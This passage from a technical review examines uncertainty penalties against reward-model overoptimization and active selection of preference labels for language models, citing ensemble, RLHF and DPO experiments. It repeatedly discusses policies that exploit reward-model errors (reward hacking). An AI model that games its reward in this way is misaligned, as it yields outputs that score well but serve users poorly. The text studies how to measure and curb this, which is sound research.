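Comparisons between an ensemble's mean and its penalized score have mostly found small effects, such as the one or two percentage points in the best-of-n experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Afrin and Shihab chose their penalty weight without looking at the test problems, and its small gain on school mathematics has a 95% interval of −1.7 to +4.2 points. There was much room for improvement, since at least one of the 32 candidates was correct for about 37% of the test problems, more than three times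 as many as the mean got right. Taking the minimum gave the same accuracy as the penalty. Averaging had a clearer effect, with five judges together beating single judges by 2.8 points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

Sun and colleagues made the comparison in reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against 8-billion-parameter reward models, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against those of GPT-4o. At their best checkpoints, the policies reached these win rates:

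| Score optimized | Best win rate | Training step of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble mean minus 0.5 × variance | 47.8% | 896 |

The ensembles delayed the decline, but the plain mean delayed it as long as the pessimistic scores did. The variance penalty scored 0.8 points higher than the plain mean but still ended below the single model. Differences this small could be due to chance, and every figure also reflects some luck because it comes from the run's best checkpoint.

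A simulation from outside reward modelling shows when an uncertainty penalty should matter more. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) estimates the value of actions from a fixed dataset that covers one action poorly. It compares choosing the action with the highest estimated value μ to choosing the one with the highest μ − 0.75σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate, with everything else kept the same. With the smallest dataset, the plain rule selected the poorly covered action in 49% of cases and the penalized rule in 23%, and the penalty raised the policy's value by 0.053. With the largest dataset, the plain rule selected that action in only 2% of cases, and the gain shrank to 0.004. A penalty therefore helps most when the optimizer would otherwise often choose options with little data, and a small gain may simply mean that it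 would seldom choose them even without the penalty.

### When training continues

The experiments so far kept the reward model fixed while the policy changed. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep collecting labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. They combined the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their rewards, taking the minimum reward or averaging their weights, and also tried using only the newest model. Gold reward rose over the rounds, with smaller gains after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far helped far more than other ways of using the data. Every design still showed a little overoptimization after four rounds. Fresh labels correct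 errors that all ensemble members share, which a penalty on disagreement cannot do.

Training can also use uncertainty without lowering any score. Pan and colleagues, for instance, use the width of their conformal intervals to give uncertain responses less weight in each policy update.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines training on a fixed set of preferences followed by further training against a reward model. A larger penalty in the first stage increased reward hacking in the second, even though it kept the policy closer to its starting point, which many expect to make the second stage safer. The first-stage penalty is on the policy's movement and not on u, so this result is not evidence against uncertainty penalties as such, but it does show that a policy constrained in one stage can still exploit the reward model in the next.

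### A penalty without reward units

The largest recent gains come from the prediction error that Yu and colleagues use as their uncertainty signal:

u(x,y) = ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖²,

Here T(x,y) is the reward model's feature vector after its tenth layer, and P(x,y) is the small network's prediction of it. Yu and colleagues trained P on the language model's own answers to as many as 5,000 problems from the GSM8K training set. The method needs only one reward model and no preference labels.

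This u is a squared distance between feature vectors, so it is not in units of reward, and r ± u is not an interval for the reward. To combine u with the score, Yu and colleagues rescaled both to mean 0 and variance 1. Their mixing weight λ ranges from 0 (selection by score alone) to 1 (selection by lowest u alone).

They drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best number of answers (N) and then at N = 512.

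| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Lowest u alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Score and u combined | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination at N = 512 beat the best result from the score alone, which a developer could reach only by knowing at which N to stop. Selecting by u alone beat the combination on BigBench-Hard and on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics than the predictor saw in training. The margin on MATH-500 is small relative to the uncertainty of about one point in each figure at N = 512.

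This method is sensitive to λ, unlike the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512, from a separate set of runs, for the method and for the variant that uses a random network as its target.

| λ | Reward-model features | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score alone) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
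| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (u alone) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Most of the improvement comes between settings of 0.2 and 0.6. At the best setting, 0.8, one standard deviation of u counts four times as much as one standard deviation of the score. Combining the two there beats the score alone by 9.8 points but u alone by only 1.2, so the reward model's score adds little to the signal that was meant to correct it.

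A more accurate predictor doesn't give a better penalty. Larger versions of P, which had about half the prediction error on the features, reached 78.4% and 80.2% at N = 512, while the simpler versions reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can reconstruct unfamiliar features so well that it no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. So P has to predict well enough on typical answers and poorly on the rest, and that balance has to be found by trial.

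They also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. Responses are normally distributed vectors, and the reward model is accurate in some directions of the vector space and wrong in the others, which have no effect on true quality. Penalizing the part of a response that lies in the wrong directions improves on plain best-of-n by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(log N). But plain best-of-n never overoptimizes in this setting, because the true quality of its choice keeps rising with N, though more slowly than it could. The theorem covers the harmless noise that Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart, but not the collapse on BigBench-Hard. It also assumes that the predictor's training data contain nothing in the wrong directions, while in the GSM8K experiment the training answers and the candidates came from the same language model.

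### Doubt about the score or a second measure of quality

If u measured only doubt about the score, the answer with the lowest u would be the one with the most reliable score, whether high or low, and should be no better on average than a random answer. Choosing a random answer is the N = 1 case, so its accuracy can't exceed the best accuracy over all N. On BigBench-Hard that best accuracy was 17.3%, but choosing the answer with the lowest u reached 22.1%, so u must carry information about correctness itself. On GSM8K and MATH-500 the same comparison is too close to settle the question.

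Some of that information concerns the format of the answer. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. Yu and colleagues show a long answer to a laundry problem, with an error and no marker, that the penalty moved from first to 996th among 1,000 candidates. A short, correct answer to another problem, with the marker, rose from 976th to first. They remark that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some break the format, and that u alone filters these out. If the grading depends on the marker, discarding every answer without one might achieve part of the same gain. Yu and colleagues compared their method with several other ways of sampling and selecting answers, but not with a format filter.

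A penalty that works because u predicts quality is still useful to a developer, but it is then a second reward model, with its own flaws that stronger optimization could exploit. Its success is also only weak evidence that u is large where the score is wrong. The results on the two harder datasets are an extreme case, because the best setting tested ignored the score entirely. There, the experiment no longer measures the value of penalizing a reward.

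Sun and colleagues also penalize uncertainty. Their reward model predicts a mean and standard deviation for each response, which define a normal distribution. They define the uncertainty u as this distribution's average overlap with those of other responses, where identical distributions have an overlap of 1 and widely separated ones an overlap near 0. With a penalty weight of λ = 10, the policy's best win rate was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for a standard reward model. The choice of λ mattered here too. Without a penalty, the result was close to the standard model's, and λ = 50 prevented stable learning.

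The overlap depends on the mean as well as the standard deviation. Suppose all distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and a typical response has a mean of 0. Another response with a mean of 0 has an overlap of 1 with the typical one, while a response with a mean of 3 has an overlap of only 0.32. With λ = 10, the penalties are 10 and 3.2, so the second response's lead grows from 3 points to almost 10. The penalty therefore favors an exceptionally high score even though both responses have the same standard deviation, which is the reverse of pessimism. When Sun and colleagues penalized the standard deviation itself, the policy did worse than with the overlap. At least part of their gain may therefore come from how the overlap reshapes the reward, and not from avoiding responses the reward model is unsure about.

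## Does asking about uncertain comparisons save labels?

The labelling test uses uncertainty to decide which comparisons people should judge, whereas a penalty uses it after they have labelled the data. Choosing comparisons this way could save a lot of labelling time, because a reward model can often predict the answer before anyone gives it. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

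Let n_random(a) be the number of labels needed to reach quality a when comparisons come at random, and n_rule(a) the number needed when a rule picks them. The saving is

S(a) = 1 − n_rule(a) / n_random(a).

Quality can mean accuracy on held-out comparisons, the performance of a policy trained with the labels, or log-likelihood, which rises as the model gives more probability to the answers people chose.

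Many experiments instead report a lead in quality at a fixed number of labels. The saving this implies depends on how fast quality improves when comparisons are chosen at random. A one-point lead in accuracy saves half the labels if accuracy rises by one point with each doubling of the labels, but only 16% if it rises by four. When the learning curve is flat, a difference small enough to be noise can therefore look like a large saving.

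### Rules for choosing the next comparison

In each round of active learning, the reward model learns from the labels collected so far, the acquisition rule scores the unlabelled comparisons, and annotators judge those with the highest scores. For an ensemble of K reward models, let p_k be member k's probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and let p be the average of the p_k.

The simplest rule asks about the least confident prediction, the one with p closest to 0.5. This is also the comparison with the largest entropy

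H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The rule needs only one reward model, but it does not separate toss-ups from gaps in the data.

The variance rule picks the comparison with the largest value of (1/K) Σ (p_k − p)². It uses probabilities, so the arbitrary constants in the members' scores do not affect it.

Information gain measures how much a label Y is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the parameters θ:

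I(θ; Y) = H(p) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if one member were known to be right, which is the aleatoric part. Some invented predictions show how the three rules differ:

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
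| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | 1 bit | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| Half 0.02, half 0.2 | 0.5 bits | 0.008 | 0.07 bits |

The least-confident rule assigns the top three rows equal priority, although a label for the pair at 0.5 would give the ensemble no information. Variance ranks the 0.4/0.6 pair above the 0.02/0.2 pair. Information gain reverses that order because the answer to the 0.02/0.2 pair is less noisy.

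Thompson sampling instead draws one ensemble member at random and acts as if that member were right, for instance by choosing the candidate it scores highest. Double Thompson sampling draws twice and compares the two chosen candidates. Both versions concentrate labels on responses that might be the best, so they rarely select a response that every member ranks low, even if the members disagree widely about how bad it is.

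### No saving on Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving tried the least-confident rule, the variance rule and Thompson sampling on a reward model with 417 million parameters. They used a pool of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer for the one with the highest score under the rule. To make the ensemble members differ, they gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so every member learned from about half the data. Over five runs per rule, no rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on a separate set of news summaries.

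A calibrated prediction of 0.5 often means that people disagree, so the good calibration of the ensemble's average predictions doesn't necessarily favor the least-confident rule. Gleave and Irving suspect that label noise varied so much between comparisons that it obscured the epistemic uncertainty, and that the rule selected comparisons on which people were split.

This doesn't explain why the variance rule failed, since it is meant to ignore toss-ups. They consider three explanations:

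- The ensemble's variance may be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
- The estimate may be good, but the rule may turn it into bad choices.
- The comparisons may all be about equally informative, so that no rule could do much better than random choice.

Gleave and Irving's experiment with labels from an oracle reward model tests only the quality of the uncertainty estimate. The rank correlation between variance and error rose from about 0.25 with three ensemble members to its maximum of 0.36 with 42, so variance explained at most 13% of the differences in error. Gleave and Irving conclude that poor estimates were largely to blame. They have only indirect evidence that the selection rule was not at fault, which is that Christiano and colleagues used a similar variance rule in 2017 and saved labels in about three quarters of their simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. Gleave and Irving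 did not test whether the comparisons were equally informative. They suggest testing this by repeatedly adding whichever comparison most improves held-out accuracy and measuring how much these best possible choices outperform random ones.

A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but the rule should still be of some use. If variance and error followed normal distributions, the largest variance among 16 comparisons would be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the error on that comparison would be about 0.6 standard deviations above average. So the variance rule probably selected pairs with larger errors than random choice did, but this brought no gain, perhaps because labels for those pairs corrected little beyond the pairs themselves.

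There was also little room for improvement. Trained on all 92,858 comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with annotators on 61.8% of test pairs (±3 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Even a rule that saved many labels might not have produced a visible lead in accuracy.

### Avoiding repeated questions

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested a different design on the same Reddit comparisons. They kept a 7-billion-parameter language model frozen and trained an ensemble of small networks on its features. In each of 75 rounds, they acquired 320 labels and retrained the ensemble from scratch. Again, choosing comparisons by information gain alone was no better than choosing them at random.

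They trace this failure to repetition. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so most prompts appeared several times with different summaries. The uncertainty estimates stay fixed while a batch fills up, so if one comparison looks informative, others with the same prompt do too. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct.

Their remedy adds a term for diversity. With the settings they chose, the score of a comparison with prompt x is

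I(θ; Y) + β·[log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)], with β = 0.01.

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th-nearest neighbor among all the prompts, n(x) counts the labelled prompts within that neighborhood, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt scores higher if it lies in a sparse region and has few labelled neighbors. Five labelled neighbors lower the score by about 0.023, about as much as the entire information gain of the 0.4/0.6 pair in the table. The method updates the count after every choice, so it quickly starts choosing prompts on other topics within the same batch.

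With this term, the reward model matched the log-likelihood it reached with randomly chosen comparisons on the Reddit summaries, using 33% fewer labels. On news summaries, which it had not trained on, it needed 68% fewer labels. Information gain alone had also helped at first on the news summaries. With language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on Reddit was about the same, at 31% to 33%.

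These savings depended on information gain as well as diversity. Results got worse when Melo and colleagues chose comparisons for diversity alone, and much worse when they replaced information gain with total uncertainty. The second result supports the idea that noisy labels mislead the least-confident rule. The experiment is therefore evidence that the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was useful, even though it would have looked like a failure in a test of information gain alone.

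It also counts against the idea that comparisons in this pool are equally informative, and it weakens Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their ensemble was too uniform because every member started from the same pretrained model. The small networks of Melo and colleagues shared even more, since they all used the same frozen features.

Repetition is a less convincing explanation of the earlier failure. Gleave and Irving took the best of 16 random candidates, or roughly the top 6%. A batch of 320 from a pool of 92,000 takes the top 0.35%, where near-duplicates are much more likely. The two experiments also use different measures of success. Accuracy can improve only if the predicted winner of some comparison changes, whereas log-likelihood can also improve if the predicted probabilities become more accurate.

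The 33% saving excludes the validation set that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. That set contained 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than the roughly 24,000 labels that the procedure acquired. The comparison with random choice is fair because both methods used the validation set, but a developer starting without labels could not achieve the full saving in this way.

### Savings in classification and control

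Ensembles have saved labels on other language tasks. Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on classification problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They added an epinet, a small network that takes BERT's features together with a random number vector z:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z).

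Here μ(x) is the ordinary prediction, φ(x) the features and σ the epinet's output. The variation of f across draws of z serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, much like disagreement across ensemble members. The epinet's designers, however, wanted joint predictions for several inputs, not only separate ones. At each training step, the program draws a batch of candidates, ranks them by variance or information gain, and trains on the highest-ranked ones.

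With half the labels, this method matched a carefully tuned model trained on the full set, and its final accuracy was higher. Rules based on total uncertainty also helped, but less. Ensembles and dropout saved labels too, but needed more computation than the epinet. This shows that uncertainty estimates can be useful even when fine-tuning starts from a single pretrained model. The evidence is weaker for preference data, where annotators often disagree. Most classification examples have an agreed answer, so high uncertainty more often reflects something the model could learn.

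In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested the rules on preferences between robot movements. They introduce PreferenceEKF, which tracks a probability distribution over the weights of a small reward network. It first trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and records the 200 main directions in which the weights moved. It then maintains a normal distribution over positions along these directions. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, shifts the mean in proportion to the prediction error and narrows the distribution where the label was informative. The method doesn't revisit old labels, so training took about a fifth as long as with an ensemble.

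The experiments used 12 simulated tasks, including walking, handling a pen and navigating mazes. A program generated the preferences from the known reward and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong. Each method chose 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000, either at random or by information gain. The table shows how much information gain raised the average log-likelihood over the whole learning curve.

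| Uncertainty estimate | Gain over random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Normal distribution around the trained weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampled weights in the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

PreferenceEKF learned more from its labels than the ensemble did, leading by 0.05 when both chose comparisons by information gain. It still led by about 0.04 when its comparisons were random and the ensemble's were chosen. Its label efficiency therefore comes mainly from the way it learns, though testing only the active methods would make its choice of questions look responsible.

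The calibration results support the same conclusion. On one walking task with three runs per method, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, it came second to the ensemble with chosen comparisons. Choosing comparisons helped the ensemble most and PreferenceEKF only a little, even though PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error. The ensemble also had more room to improve, because it was far behind with random comparisons.

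The acquisition rule also mattered. The two strongest methods, PreferenceEKF and the one that samples last-layer weights, no longer improved on random choice when Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or the least-confident rule. Whether the same estimates beat random choice thus depended on the rule, a possibility that Gleave and Irving had considered unlikely for their own experiment.

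Zhou and Biyik also found limits to these savings. With preference labels from crowd workers, no method did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones; they suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences. When they trained policies on the learned rewards, all methods led to similar performance, despite clear differences in log-likelihood.

### Choosing comparisons to train a policy

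Labels can also train a language model directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. A comparison that resolves uncertainty about the reward is not necessarily a good example for training the language model.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of labels directly. Thirty language models of very different sizes each answered about 60,000 prompts, and an ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the reward r and uncertainty u of each response. For each prompt, a rule picked two responses and a large language model judged which was better. The team then trained one model with DPO and a separate reward model on these comparisons.

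Their pure-uncertainty rule picks the pair with the widest interval for the preference probability. Their new rule DeltaUCB instead picks the pair for which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. It maximizes

σ((r + βu) − (r′ − βu′)),

so both a large predicted gap and large uncertainty raise the score. A second new rule, reversed double Thompson sampling, draws a plausible reward for each response and takes the best, then draws again and takes the worst. The table shows improvements over the untrained starting model, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

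| How the pair was chosen | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest interval | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. For the reward model it was slightly better, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. The judge's ratings suggest that the preferred responses in the most uncertain pairs were too weak, averaging only 3.7 on a five-point scale, because the rule favored small, erratic models. Double Thompson sampling paired excellent responses, with averages of 4.9 and 4.6, but they differed too little for the model to learn much from them. The two new rules paired good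 preferred responses with much worse rejected ones.

DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the new rules than with 60,000 random ones, saving at least five sixths of the labels. The advantage for reward models is less certain. In five repeat runs, DeltaUCB averaged 0.282 and reversed double Thompson sampling averaged 0.277, about the same as the 0.278 reported for random selection. The advantage for DPO remained in the repeat runs.

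It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from uncertainty. Taking the judge's best and worst responses did nearly as well without any uncertainty estimate, although the judge had to rate all 30 responses. The team tried only 1 and 2 for β. Setting β to 0 would select the comparison with the largest predicted gap and show whether u adds anything.

The poor result for double Thompson sampling contrasts with *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), in which Dwaracherla and colleagues used the same rule with an epinet and achieved high performance with far fewer queries. Their agent fitted a reward model to simulated human feedback as the feedback arrived, and used the model to find better responses. Repeatedly comparing strong candidates helps with that task. Melikidze and colleagues were instead collecting a dataset to train other models, and the lack of contrast between responses hurt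 those models' performance.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, examined DPO in which the policy keeps producing new responses during training. Their rule has two steps. It first selects the prompts with the highest policy entropy, estimated from M sampled responses as

−(1/M) Σ log π(y_m | x).

It then selects the pairs of responses to these prompts whose implicit rewards differ most. In DPO, the implicit reward is proportional to log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

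Neither step measures a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Policy entropy is high for a request with many good answers, such as "write a poem", even if the reward of each answer is well known. The second step selects pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. A large difference means the policy already strongly favors one response, so this step selects the most confident predictions. The experiment tests a popular way of choosing comparisons, but its outcome isn't evidence for or against ensemble variance or information gain.

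Oh and colleagues trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions, with judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The rule for choosing pairs did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long. The extra time could be worthwhile if the rule saved enough human work, but it did not reliably save any in these experiments.

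The rule did make training steadier for Gemma-2B, a model prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were about 15 because only some runs collapsed. With pairs the rule chose, the average change was less than half a point. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

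### Pools, baselines and uncounted labels

Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both looked for large gaps in quality, but only the second group saved labels. A likely reason is that Oh and colleagues drew all candidate responses from one policy, whose answers to a prompt tend to be similar, while Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from 30 models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. When they restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, results got substantially worse, but a pool of only the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with the full set.

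How well random selection works also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did remarkably well once there were enough of them. The new rules still reached their best results with far fewer comparisons, so their advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. An experiment that measures only the final score after training on a large dataset could miss this reduction in labels entirely.

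The starting model also matters, and some of its knowledge may come from labels left out of the count. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a reward model that already performed strongly, so the rule could tell good responses from bad ones from the start. A developer in a specialized field, where expert labels are most expensive, may have no such model. The ensemble's first predictions would then be poor, and so would the first choices of which comparisons to label.

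## What a good or bad outcome shows about the estimate

A developer who penalizes uncertain responses and sees gold reward rise will be inclined to trust the uncertainty estimate. The reasoning runs:

1. The procedure used u.
2. The outcome improved.
3. The improvement came through u.
4. Therefore u tracks the reward model's error.

An experiment's design settles the first premise, and its results the second. The third is a causal claim, so testing it requires a comparison in which only the information in u differs.

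Without that comparison, an improvement is weak evidence that u tracks error. Suppose a penalized ensemble beats a single reward model 90% of the time if u tracks error and 80% if it doesn't, because averaging helps either way. Starting from even odds, an improvement should raise the probability that u tracks error only to 53%. If a better control cut the 80% to 20%, the same improvement would raise it to 82%.

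Even with the third premise, the conclusion does not quite follow. u did produce the improvement that Yu, Wu and Block found on BigBench-Hard, but probably because it predicted correctness.

### A gain from random rewards

Rewards that carry no information can still improve a model's accuracy on math problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatically checked answers, describes experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward runs, researchers would have credited all 29.1 points to the correctness of the rewards.

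Researchers still dispute why random rewards improved Qwen's results. Random rewards did little for other model families and sometimes harmed their performance. One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced marginal and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites another study that attributes the original gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

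An uncertainty penalty needs the same kind of control. The simplest is to shuffle u among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the sizes of the penalties but breaks their link to particular responses. In the invented example of two answers about a charitable company, the unpenalized mean always picks the repetitive answer. With λ = 1, the penalty always picks the plain one, which scores 0.9 against −0.4 for the repetitive one. Shuffling swaps the two penalties half the time, and the repetitive answer then scores 1.3 against −0.8 for the plain one. The shuffled penalty therefore still picks the plain answer half the time, so half of the apparent gain requires no information from u about which response is more uncertain.

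Shuffling helps here because it makes the choice more random, and picking at random is better than picking by an overoptimized score. Shuffling hurts when the score is still a good guide. A penalty therefore has to beat both the shuffled version and the plain mean.

### Other causes of a better result

Averaging is the easiest rival explanation to rule out, by giving the comparison method an averaged ensemble with the same size and compute budget. With clean labels, the plain mean did as well as the pessimistic scores of Coste and colleagues. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this control. Its method computes a reward by averaging over possible future outcomes, so its gain could have come from averaging alone. The team gave the baseline averaged ensembles of 5 and then 20 reward models, and the baseline did not improve, which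 rules out plain averaging as the source of the gain.

A penalty may also help only because it keeps the policy from moving as far. Take the invented best-of-n curve from the warning test, where gold reward is d(1 − 0.25·d) and d is the square root of the KL divergence. A policy that moves to d = 3 has a gold reward of 0.75. A penalty that only stops it at d = 2 raises this to 1, a gain of a third, although the curve is the same. Comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence would show no gain. If u identifies overrated responses, the penalized policy should have the higher gold reward at equal KL divergence.

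*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a result that fits both accounts. In a summarization task, optimizing the ensemble mean led to overoptimization. Adding the uncertainty penalty removed it and raised gold reward, but proxy reward fell. The team suggests that proxy reward fell because the penalty limits exploration of unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad, as a general brake on the policy would.

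If u is good at indicating when to stop, a comparison at matched KL divergence does not show that benefit. A fair test of u as a stopping signal compares it with a KL threshold that the developer has chosen from earlier runs.

Tuning λ can make noise look like a gain. Suppose u is useless and five values of λ all give the same true result, but each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the five will look about 1.2 points better than it is. Tuning also hides errors in the size of u. If every u is half as large as it should be, doubling λ, or quadrupling it for a variance penalty, restores the right penalties. Hahami and colleagues point out that calibration becomes essential once theory fixes λ in advance. Choosing λ on separate prompts removes the false gain, but only a λ derived without any gold labels also tests the size of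 u.

### Length, quality and the judge

Many uncertainty measures grow with the length of a response. One common measure for language models uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 50 tokens has 0.005, so the longer answer looks far more uncertain. A penalty based on such a measure may succeed because it shortens the responses.

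To check this, researchers can predict u from length alone and use the prediction as the penalty. If the prediction works as well as u, the rest of u adds nothing. That result wouldn't prove that u's relation to length is spurious, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information in longer answers. It also argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimization to others, so shorter responses don't necessarily exploit the reward model less.

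Length is especially misleading when the judge is also sensitive to it. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) scored eight uncertainty measures for question answering by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has a lower uncertainty than an incorrect one. They proved that judging errors unrelated to u add noise but favor no method. For example, if the true AUROC is 0.8 and a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, the measured value is 0.74. Errors that correlate with u can raise or lower the measured value and change the ranking of methods.

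Experiments on four datasets and four language models confirmed this. When answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty measures. When language models judged the answers, length came last. The language-model judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers.

A gold reward model can cause the same distortion. If it scores long answers too low, any penalty that grows with length will raise gold reward. If the gold and proxy models both score lists too high, the gold score won't show the damage when a policy fills its answers with lists. An independent judge can reveal both problems. It could be people, a set of checkable answers, or a model from another family with different training data. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model to estimate uncertainty and to judge the answers.

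Real quality is harder than length to separate from uncertainty, but checking u on responses the proxy underrates helps. If u measures doubt about the score, it should be large wherever the score is far off, whether too high or too low. If u is instead a second measure of quality, it should be large for overrated responses and small for underrated ones. Experiments with a gold model already contain the data for this comparison, once the proxy and gold scores are on a common scale.

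### Failures with other causes

A bad outcome does not by itself show that u is poor, either. The estimate is at fault only if a better one would have improved the outcome. When their labelling experiment failed, Gleave and Irving considered whether the estimate was poor, the selection rule was poor, or the pool offered little to gain. A penalty can fail for similar reasons, and λ may also be unsuitable.

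Bukharin and colleagues show that the outcome depends heavily on how the estimate is used. They expected a direct penalty on disagreement to add noise to training, because disagreement was a poor guide on ordinary samples. Instead, they used the responses that their adversarial policy had found by seeking disagreement. They added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, with these responses marked as rejected, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the adversarial policy no longer succeeded, and policies could train against the resulting reward models for three times as many steps as usual before reward hacking appeared. If a penalty had failed on ordinary responses, that would therefore have been a poor reason to discard this u.

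### A precedent from offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline model-based reinforcement learning had to judge uncertainty penalties several years earlier. They train a neural network on a fixed record of past behavior to predict the next state from the current state and action, then train a policy inside this learned model. The policy can exploit the model's errors, much as a language model can exploit a reward model's. But for simulated robots, researchers can measure those errors by running the simulator.

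Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract λu(s,a) from the reward. Their guarantee requires u to bound the model's error everywhere:

D(T̂(s,a), T(s,a)) ≤ u(s,a) for every s and a,

where T gives the true distribution of the next state, T̂ the predicted one, and D measures the distance between them. Let η(π) be the true return of policy π, meaning its expected sum of discounted rewards, and η̂(π) its return in the learned model. Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the paths that π takes in the model. Then

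η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − λ·ε(π), with λ = γc.

Here γ is the discount factor, and c limits how much a wrong next state can change the later return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, then c = 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and λ = 9.

MOPO looks for the policy π* that maximizes the right-hand side, which gives

η(π*) ≥ η(π) − 2λ·ε(π) for every policy π.

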